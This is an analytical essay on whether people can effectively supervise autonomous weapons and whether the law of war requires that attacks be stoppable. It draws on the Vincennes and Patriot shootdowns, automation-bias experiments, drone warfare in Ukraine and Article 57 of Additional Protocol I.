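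Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the petty officer, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack. *Machine Failing* favours a simpler explanation, that the crew had too much information on badly designed displays. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. The consoles showed altitude as a number but had no indicator of whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued with his boss for such an indicator and lost.

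The crew may also have confused track numbers, the labels used to call up an aircraft's data. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's number, and the old number then passed to an American aircraft that was coming in to land far away. The tapes offer some support for this. About two minutes before the launch, somebody on Vincennes briefly called up the old number and would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. That is much closer to the speed the crew reported than the airliner's actual speed was.

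Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

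This is some of the best evidence for the view that people can make a weapon less reliable. But an automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner. The system could not identify types of aircraft, and a program set to engage any aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have fired.

### Experiments on watching and trusting machines

In experiments, researchers can control a machine's errors and count how often people notice them. Norman Mackworth's 1948 study of vigilance was prompted by wartime radar operators missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

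An air-defence supervisor may wait far longer for a real failure. The general who asked Hawley to investigate Patriot described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Automation bias is a different problem because it can affect someone who is wide awake. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use a simplified flight simulator. Some had only their instruments, while others also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

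When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for those without an aid. Missing an event in this way is an error of omission. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, which is an error of commission. Both Patriot shootdowns resemble errors of commission, but the Patriot crews did not have infallible instruments to check the software against.

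Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, argued in a 2004 paper on decision aids against high levels of automation for military command under time pressure. Her reason was that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution. She and Stephanie Guerlain then tested 42 U.S. Navy personnel on a simulator for redirecting missiles in flight. Participants handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that measure, ten weapons in the earlier workload example would bring an operator close to the limit.

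People differ in how much they defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make supervision worse before longer training made it better.

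The survey respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the students in the flight simulator were not professionals either. The simulator's aid also failed far more often than a fielded weapon should. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a Patriot crew would err. Rarer failures could even be harder to catch, because a long run of correct results gives people reason to stop checking. The direction of the effect is more likely to apply to real crews than its size, since trained crews in Iraq also accepted a machine's wrong classification with lives at stake.

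### Can training and better design fix this?

Defenders of supervision can reasonably reply that the Patriot crews had poor training, poor links and an awkward mode of operation, and that an army could improve all three. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, with Merrill Rosenblatt, found that training participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. They also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did, which counts against simply adding another person at the console. In another experiment, Skitka and her colleagues made participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, and both kinds of error became less common.

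After 2003, the Army tried a broader remedy. It rewrote software, changed training and tested a new coordination centre that would let more people see the air picture. In the operational test, which Hawley's team observed in 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test is weak evidence about whether good training works, because instructors had completed the scheduled events without bringing the crews up to the required standard.

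By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and instructors were teaching crews how to question its classifications. Yet Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events went "off-script". Courses had not become much longer, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He would prefer crews to practise on hard, unfamiliar cases until they learn when to trust the software. His models are nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where organisations have kept accident rates low by encouraging people to remain wary. He gives no figures for how much this approach would reduce errors on Patriot.

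Design changes seem more promising, at least where a specific piece of information was missing. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British board's findings on the Tornado, recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. Measures like these rely less on a supervisor's concentration, and the two IFF measures could remove the false alarm before it reached a Patriot crew. A console that clearly stated that "ready" would launch a missile might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown.

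Such changes are hard to make in time. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which contractors finalize the requirements early and operators try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

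### Is a nominal supervisor better than none?

In the flight simulator, students with the aid still noticed more than half of the events it missed and refused about a third of its wrong instructions. If those instructions had been strikes, an inattentive supervisor would have stopped some that an unsupervised weapon would have carried out. But the students had perfect instruments and could act on what they saw. A supervisor who sees only the software's conclusion, as the crew that shot down the Tornado more or less did, has much less chance of catching a mistake. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

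A count of stopped strikes also leaves out a supervisor's effect on other people's decisions. Patriot's developers and testers knew that the software misclassified targets, but they assumed that operators would compensate. Hawley points out that nobody verified this in testing. If the Army had regarded Patriot as unsupervised, it might have narrowed the classification criteria, kept the system out of automatic mode or insisted on safe corridors for returning aircraft. If a nominal supervisor's presence leads an army to field a weapon that it would otherwise have restricted, people can be worse protected than they would be with no supervisor.

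Before deploying a weapon, an army could test whether crews catch its mistakes. It could insert false targets into realistic exercises without warning the crews, and count how many of the weapon's attacks on those targets the crews stop in the time available. If they stop very few, the army should set the weapon's limits as though no one were supervising it.

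## Why do militaries want to remove the operator from the moment of action?

Supervisors sometimes miss a weapon's mistakes, but armed forces usually give other reasons for wanting to remove the operator. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), written by two teachers at the U.S. Naval War College, makes the standard case that remotely operated weapons need too many people, stop working when an enemy cuts the link, and may be too slow. It predicted that "operational realities" would probably lead the United States to take humans out of the loop. Schmitt and Thurnher were arguing against a ban proposed by Human Rights Watch, and had little combat experience to draw on.

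Militaries say that operators can lose their link to a weapon because of jamming or because the mission requires radio silence. Attacks can also be too fast or too numerous for an operator to pay attention to each one. Enemies hunt drone operators as well, which is a reason to move them away from the scene.

### Jammed links in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the radio signals the pilot needs. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers with a range of 200 to 300 metres protect valuable equipment, so pilots lose control just before impact. Larger jammers, which run on generators, cover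 much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

Terminal guidance was the main technical response to jamming. With a Ukrainian system called VGI-9, the pilot flies the drone to the target area while watching an on-screen measure of interference. If jamming breaks the link, a "cruise control" mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds and locks on to a target, and the software steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

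A drone can be without a link to its pilot for only a very short time. At 100 kilometres per hour, it crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. CSIS gives an average recognition range of about a kilometre in combat, so the pilot can often choose the target before the drone reaches the jammer.

Pilots say they need this help. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says that "without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

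But some Ukrainian drones avoid jamming while keeping the pilot connected. They unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries the video and commands with no radio signal to jam. These now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The figure covers only one force, and a cable limits range and can snag or break. Even so, a force under some of the heaviest jamming in the world now mostly uses drones that a person can steer until impact.

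Jamming is therefore a good reason to let software finish an attack that a person has started. It is a reason to let software choose the target only in areas that are too far away for a cable and too heavily jammed for any radio link. In those areas, a commander can still set strict limits on area, time and target type.

### What terminal guidance did to hit rates

The most often quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Its researchers relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, which is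 still higher than CSIS's starting figure of 10–20 per cent.

| Drones and pilots | Source | Reported hit rate | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | CSIS | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | CSIS | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Manual | Official quoted by GZERO Media | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | CSIS | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The last column is one divided by the hit rate. Its values fit CSIS's statement that a target which used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. The hit rate with guidance is roughly double that of a skilled pilot and about five times the lowest figures. CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times.

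Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of drone on the same targets in the same conditions. Pilots may save the guided drones for large vehicles in clear weather. CSIS also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough, and it attributes earlier failures to pilot error and moving targets as well as jamming. The improvement is probably real and large, but the exact multiple isn't reliable.

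Ukraine accordingly began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, out of nearly two million drones in total. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted to raise their share of its drone purchases from 0.5 per cent to at least half in 2025.

První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) describes standard tests that Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, was running by September 2026. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six of seven manufacturers passed. Brave1 also reported that successful hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Brave1 exists to promote this technology, and its count of hits would rise with the number of guided drones even if their accuracy stayed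 the same.

In these tests the operator still decided when to activate the autonomous mode, so the reported gains come almost entirely from automating the steering. They are little evidence of what an army would gain by also automating the choice of target.

### Has any drone chosen its own target?

In March 2025, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not ready. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both sides as still moving toward fully AI-powered drones. Since then, evidence of two exceptions has emerged, in addition to the Ukrainian reports about Russia's V2U.

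The first is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described to New Scientist roughly two years after it took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to the summary in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked by themselves. People later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. This is a developer's account, and wreckage in a combat zone does not show which weapon caused it. Ukraine has not adopted the technology widely.

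The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific place. But Ukrainian investigators who examined this and other wrecks believe they can prove that Russia lets software choose the final target. Experts think these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

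These accounts all go back to reporting by The New York Times, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising the case. Readable software is still far stronger evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, because it shows what the drone could recognise, though perhaps not everything it did on that flight. The drone also failed to reach its apparent target, the petrol station. It flew into a wall, and the debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The software therefore did not select the people who died, even if it selected the petrol station.

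An older and more famous claim has much less evidence to support it. In March 2021, the United Nations panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

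Many news reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel had not identified a specific strike in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or anyone killed that way. It described what the weapon was programmed to do and offered no evidence, such as flight logs or recovered software, of which mode was used. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to approve an attack. The report is good evidence that Kargu-2 drones were in Libya, but it doesn't establish whether operators or the drones chose the targets.

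### Attacks too fast for a person

Schmitt and Thurnher feared that a force with people in the loop would always react more slowly than an enemy without them, and would lose the initiative. Seconds do matter in missile defence, but supervised defensive guns already fire without waiting for approval. The need for speed justifies dropping approval for each shot, but removing the stop button would save no more time, because a supervisor who does not intervene causes no delay.

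There is little recent evidence that weapons used for attack need to react faster than a human can. The best evidence concerns steering. CSIS reports a delay of two to three seconds between a first-person-view (FPV) drone and its pilot. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot will struggle to hit it by steering manually. But the pilot usually still has time to decide whether to attack it.

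The argument for removing the operator from the moment of action is strongest for a future battle in which both sides use large numbers of fast autonomous weapons, but errors would also spread fastest in such a battle.

### More weapons than people

Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that operating one American Predator drone may take at least 55 people. Many of them are technicians and intelligence analysts, and an autonomous Predator would still need repairs and intelligence. Removing the person who approves the strike would therefore reduce the crew only slightly.

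Ukraine's shortage is more serious, because Russia has far more soldiers. Here too, terminal guidance has done much to ease the shortage without removing the pilot. A team that launches 90 drones would hit about 11 targets if each target took eight or nine drones, and about 60 if each took one or two. CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use the guided systems in half an hour to a day, so an army can find pilots more easily. That training covers how to operate the drone, but the Patriot crews' experience suggests that learning to recognise when its software is wrong takes longer.

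The number of weapons would be a much stronger reason to remove the operator if militaries used real swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves. In early 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with these in Ukraine. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Nobody could study every target for a force that size. One person could still halt the whole swarm after the first bad strike, or release it in small groups, each limited to a certain number of attacks. Large numbers therefore justify less supervision of each weapon, but they also make it more valuable to be able to stop all the weapons at once.

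### Missions that must stay silent

Live supervision is hardest under water. Radio waves at the frequencies that carry video fade within a very short distance in seawater. Sound travels much further, but only at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message to a weapon 15 kilometres away takes 10 seconds to arrive and a reply takes another 10. Sound can also reveal the sender's position. For these reasons, many torpedoes trail a wire back to the submarine, but a weapon that waits on the seabed for weeks or travels hundreds of kilometres cannot use one.

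There is little combat evidence on unsupervised undersea weapons. CSIS lists undersea autonomy among the challenges Ukraine has yet to solve, so the war there has not been a real test of them.

Radio silence also matters in the air, because an enemy can locate a drone by its transmissions. A drone that is not transmitting can still receive, so commanders could broadcast a coded recall order without exposing it. They could call off the mission after a ceasefire or a change of plan, but they could not veto a bad target, because the drone would send back no picture or confirmation. Under water, even a recall order may not get through, and control then depends entirely on the limits set before activation. Those limits can be fairly strict, since a submarine's acoustic signature is a narrow target profile and submarines rarely carry civilians.

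### Operators as targets

Drone pilots fight under constant threat of detection and counterattack. The Ukrainian military's main aim for its technology is to take soldiers out of direct combat, which CSIS calls an "existential necessity" given Russia's advantage in numbers. The officials CSIS interviewed had reason to stress the danger, but nobody doubts that it exists.

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces carried out their first fully unmanned operation, attacking Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators still controlled the machines by hand from a distance. They kept their communication links and could pay attention to what they were doing.

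Distance protects pilots less when they must stay within range of a radio or a cable. A fire-and-forget drone would let them launch and leave at once. Militaries can also reduce the danger by placing antennas away from the crew or passing the signal through relays, although relays are not always available. Where none of this works, the danger is a reason to allow a short unsupervised flight against a target that a person chose before leaving, but not to let the drone keep searching for hours afterwards.

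### What the United States is building

In July 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He said "Ukraine's lesson" was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each of the armed services will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

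The planning team, Project Agincourt, wrote in a memo of 30 November that the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and that the command is to begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the approved mission, which includes "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange".

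The announced plans for the new command are about buying and using cheap drones in large numbers, although its name suggests a decision to remove operators. An "unmanned" drone may have a pilot watching every second of its flight, and the plans include new military careers in robotics. The plans do create a strong demand for large numbers of drones, and some of the people shaping them would profit from it. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of Anduril, was a guest at Hegseth's speech and will help to direct a related project on the future of warfare. Whether the new command will keep its drones under supervision depends on rules that the Pentagon has not yet settled, including the directive on autonomous weapons, which it is reviewing.

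### What a commander loses without a link

Orders can change after a weapon is launched. A drone flying 20 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour is in the air for 12 minutes, long enough for friendly troops to capture the vehicle it is heading for. The problem is far worse with a loitering munition. One that can search for nine hours, launched an hour before a ceasefire, could attack up to eight hours after the ceasefire begins. A strict time limit removes most of this risk but also most of the benefit of loitering.

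Unsupervised weapons may also attack their own side. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so a target profile based on a vehicle's shape cannot distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module, ZIR, that recognises infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, but these categories do not indicate which side a target belongs to. To reduce this risk, commanders can send such weapons only into areas where they have no troops. That requires everyone to know where everyone else is, which will be difficult for an army whose jammers regularly disrupt its own drones.

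An enemy can exploit the software too. CSIS reports that AI can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that engineers must keep retraining the models as the enemy changes its methods. The software in the Molniya wreckage was readable. Whoever recovers a drone like that could test decoys against a copy of its software until one works, and the same decoy might then fool every drone with that version. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software partly to prevent such copying.

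A person watching the video can also mistake a decoy for a target, but can become suspicious after the first few wasted strikes and stop the rest. A limit on the number of attacks also caps the waste, but the remaining drones would not adjust after the wasted strikes. Limits are therefore a worse substitute for a live link when the problem is deception than when it is jamming or silence.

### When two automatic forces meet

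Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed, uncrewed boats whose software returns fire five seconds after an attack. One boat fires by mistake, and both governments need ten minutes to find out and order a halt. By then the two sides could have exchanged 120 shots. If a person had to approve each reply and took two minutes to do so, they would have exchanged about five.

Schmitt and Thurnher want speed to win battles, but that speed could also make battles harder to avoid. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation described in 2020, set in a future Asia with many autonomous systems, the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with imagined technology is weak evidence. The war in Ukraine adds little more, because the armies there are already fighting and a clash between two drones has little room to escalate the conflict by accident.

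A limit on shots would help in this case. If each side's boats could fire only twice before a person authorised more, the exchange would end after four shots, even without communications. But as with Scharre's patrolling drone, even the first shot might start a war, so in a crisis a person should have to approve it. A boat that loses its link during a crisis should therefore hold fire, unless its government would rather risk a war than lose the boat.

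### Do commanders want to give up control?

Many officers dislike close control of any subordinate. Most Western armed forces profess "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this approach to increasingly capable machines. They argue that demands for constant human control assume fairly simple machines and amount to micromanagement.

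This is a fair objection to making a person approve every turn of a drone, but it is less persuasive as an argument for doing without supervision. Hepworth and colleagues list monitoring and assessing the situation and progress as one of four functions of mission command, and a commander who cannot observe or recall a weapon cannot do that. Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a column of trucks will stop on finding that it now carries refugees, but a weapon that only matches trucks to a target profile will not. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines "Yes and No" on several of the principles.

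Ukraine's military has more reason than almost any other to remove the operator, but its officials told CSIS that they want as much autonomy as possible in everything except the decision to attack, which they want to leave to people. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that Ukrainian pilots still fly their drones manually to the target, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

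It is hard to know how much of this restraint reflects a preference for human control. CSIS also says the technology was not good enough in early 2025, and an army gives up little by promising not to use a weapon that doesn't work. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will lead armies to take targeting decisions away from humans as the drones improve. If Ukraine keeps its pilots once the software can reliably find targets without them, that will be much better evidence that commanders value control for its own sake.

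## Does the law of war require that an attack can be stopped after activation?

International humanitarian law limits how much control commanders may give up. The most relevant rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Thurnher regard the precautions in Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

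No rule says outright that a person must be able to stop a weapon after activation. Lawyers who believe in such a requirement derive it from three duties in Article 57:

- **Constant care.** Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all their military operations.
- **Feasible precautions.** Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and tactics.
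- **Cancelling or suspending.** Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack may not go on once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The last duty could prohibit attacks by weapons that do not respond after activation, since nobody can cancel such attacks, but its wording leaves this unclear. It does not say who must cancel, and it applies only to an "attack", which may or may not have begun while the weapon is still searching. Sources also differ on how strict the duty is. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, summarise the treaty as saying, without qualification, that the attacker must cancel or suspend. The ICRC says that attackers must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend. The unqualified version could rule out any attack that nobody can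 call off, while the ICRC's version does not.

For example, a commander sends a loitering munition to search for air-defence radars around a town for two hours. Fifty minutes in, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital, and a reconnaissance drone reports this to the commander's headquarters. Twenty minutes later, the radar starts transmitting and the munition detects it.

The radar is still a lawful target, because a military radar is a military objective wherever it stands. Whether the attacker must cancel therefore depends on proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to patients and staff would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The size of the warhead, the radar's distance from the wards and the radar's importance all matter. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may judge the value of one radar as part of a concerted attack on a whole air-defence system.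 The attacker's own duties still apply even if the enemy broke the law by parking the radar there. Suppose the harm would clearly be excessive, so that nobody who knew the facts could lawfully order the strike.

### When does the attack begin?

Under the Protocol, an attack is any violent act against the enemy, offensive or defensive. The definition does not specify when an attack starts. The exact start hardly matters for a rifle shot, but in the example 70 minutes pass between launch and detection.

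Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe two ways to decide when an attack starts. One is to ask when somebody or something comes into direct danger. That could be as soon as the munition begins to search, because anything in the area might then match its target profile, or later, when the software identifies a possible target or selects it for a strike. The other is to look for the human act that starts the violence. The 1996 rules on landmines (Amended Protocol II) apply their ban on indiscriminate use to the "placement" of a mine, and activation is probably the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. A weapon that is activated far away and starts searching only on arrival may be an exception.

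The ICRC considers every strike a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. Its main reason is that people must make the legal judgements, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. This is convincing for a weapon that nobody can communicate with, but less so for a supervised weapon, whose operator can still judge each strike as it comes up. On the ICRC's view, the attack on the radar is already under way at minute 50, so headquarters must cancel it, if it can, when it learns about the hospital.

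Not everyone accepts that the attack begins at activation, and the United States has suggested that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. If the attack on the radar began only at minute 70, the duty to cancel would last only for the few seconds of the dive. But the attacker must also verify the target and weigh the civilian harm before attacking, and nobody is doing either at minute 70. An army that prefers the later starting point would have to argue that the commander's judgement from 70 minutes earlier still holds, or that the software can make a new one.

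Even if the attack counts as starting later, headquarters still may not ignore the report, because the duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole and so already applies at minute 50.

The end of an attack can be just as unclear. Suppose an operator orders the munition to circle outside the town at minute 50, then sends it back ten minutes later with the hospital's surroundings excluded. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while a suspended and resumed attack may not. The new instructions make it hard to tell which this is. The operator would be wise to make a new assessment anyway, having just learned that the first one was out of date.

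### What must the user foresee?

If the attack begins at activation, the commander has to judge every possible strike at that point. The ICRC adds that this judgement must cover reasonably foreseeable changes while the weapon operates, and believes that a user can make it only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes.

It was foreseeable that a mobile radar might end up near the town's hospital, because crews move these radars to protect them from attack and the hospital is on the map. The commander should therefore have excluded the hospital's surroundings or kept the flight short, even though nobody could have predicted that this radar would move there at minute 50.

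How certain the commander must be about an attack's effects is unsettled. Bruun and colleagues drew on a workshop in Stockholm in November 2022, where 27 legal experts discussed how the law applies to autonomous weapons. They report a common view that the law does not require certainty, but it sets no maximum failure rate, and there is no agreed level of acceptable doubt. The experts said a user should know, among other things, what kinds of people or objects could trigger a strike, what conditions could affect the weapon, the risk of error, and how and when the user can still interact with the weapon. A commander who launches without knowing whether the radio link will last would lack the last of these.

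States and experts also seem to agree that a strike that hits civilians by mistake does not violate the law if nobody foresaw the error and the attacker took due care. If the hospital had been a clinic that opened that morning in an unmarked building, the strike could have killed patients without anyone breaking the law.

Schmitt and Thurnher are fairly close to the ICRC on what a commander must do at activation, although they are usually cited as opponents of its approach. They distinguish between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful weapon. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, nobody could use it in any circumstances without unduly endangering civilians. Even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would not meet that definition, because a commander could use it against tanks in a remote desert or warships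 far from shipping routes. The absence of a human in the loop is therefore no reason to call all autonomous weapons unlawful.

But a weapon that is lawful only because it is meant for areas without civilians must be able to stay inside them. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a time limit is arguably necessary too, since few places are always free of civilians. They also write that the decision to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs after a human last programmed it. For example, planners may have studied the daily movements of people in the target area, and those movements change. Commanders who expect jamming or send a weapon underwater should assume that launch is their last chance to make a decision.

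The two sides differ more over minute 50. Schmitt and Thurnher do not think anyone has to be watching then, provided the decision at minute 0 was reasonable. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, it wants the weapon to be able to destroy or neutralise itself effectively. It also calls for a backup that switches off the weapon once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose.

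These are mostly proposals for a new treaty. The ICRC is more cautious about existing law, and says that the duty of precaution "may" require an attacker to choose a weapon that allows intervention. It says more firmly that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack.

### A working link, a jammed link and no link

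**With a working link**, headquarters must call off the strike once it knows about the hospital. The case is harder when the information exists but never reaches the person who could use it. For example, the intelligence staff may have seen the reconnaissance picture while the munition's operator was busy with another drone. Because Article 57 requires cancellation when a problem "becomes apparent", an army could be tempted to look less closely.

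According to the ICRC, commanders must do everything feasible to obtain up-to-date information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A working link therefore makes more precautions feasible, which creates a duty to have somebody watch the feed and pass on warnings. An ICRC commentary from 1987, which Bruun and colleagues quote, similarly states that when an attacker using long-range weapons has no direct view of the target, "even greater caution is required".

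If the link is jammed, headquarters cannot reach the munition even though it knows about the hospital. It still has to try any remaining means of contact, such as another frequency or a relay aircraft. It could also telephone the hospital. Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and 20 minutes might be enough to move patients away from one side of a building.

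If none of this works, headquarters has probably not breached the duty to cancel, at least in the ICRC's version of it. The important legal question is then whether the decision to launch at minute 0 was lawful. Forces that operate air-defence radars are likely to have jammers too, so a commander who counted on the link probably acted unreasonably. The commander should also have considered what the munition would do if it lost contact. If it keeps searching for targets, the assessment at launch has to cover the full two hours, as though there were no link. If it comes down in open country after five minutes without contact, the assessment has to cover much less unsupervised flight, but the enemy can then defeat the weapon by jamming it.

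**If the munition was designed without a link**, the report at minute 50 cannot affect it. Headquarters can only warn the hospital. Whether the attack was lawful depends on the decisions about area, duration and weapon that the commander made before launch.

Shortening each flight can by itself greatly reduce the time that the hospital is at risk. With a single two-hour flight, the radar's arrival at minute 50 puts the hospital at risk for the remaining 70 minutes. If the commander instead launches three munitions one after the other, each with a time limit of 40 minutes, the second is in the air until minute 80. The hospital is then at risk for 30 minutes, and planners can keep the third munition away from it. If the radar is equally likely to move at any moment, the average period of risk is half the length of a flight, or 60 minutes with one long flight and 20 minutes with three short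 ones.

In this example the radar starts transmitting at minute 70, so the second munition would still hit it. Shorter flights reduce the risk but don't remove it, and they use up more munitions. Whether they are feasible depends on how many munitions the commander has.

### Can the choice of weapon itself be unlawful?

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker's failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. This could matter when an autonomous weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene or makes advance warning impossible.

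Schmitt and Thurnher similarly conclude that the law forbids attackers to use an autonomous weapon if they can expect it to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one. The rule doesn't apply if the human-controlled weapon would lower the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk. They regard this rule as the key to the whole controversy and a reason why a ban is unnecessary. The rule seems fairly secure, since both these two military lawyers, who oppose a ban, and an organisation that wants a new treaty accept it.

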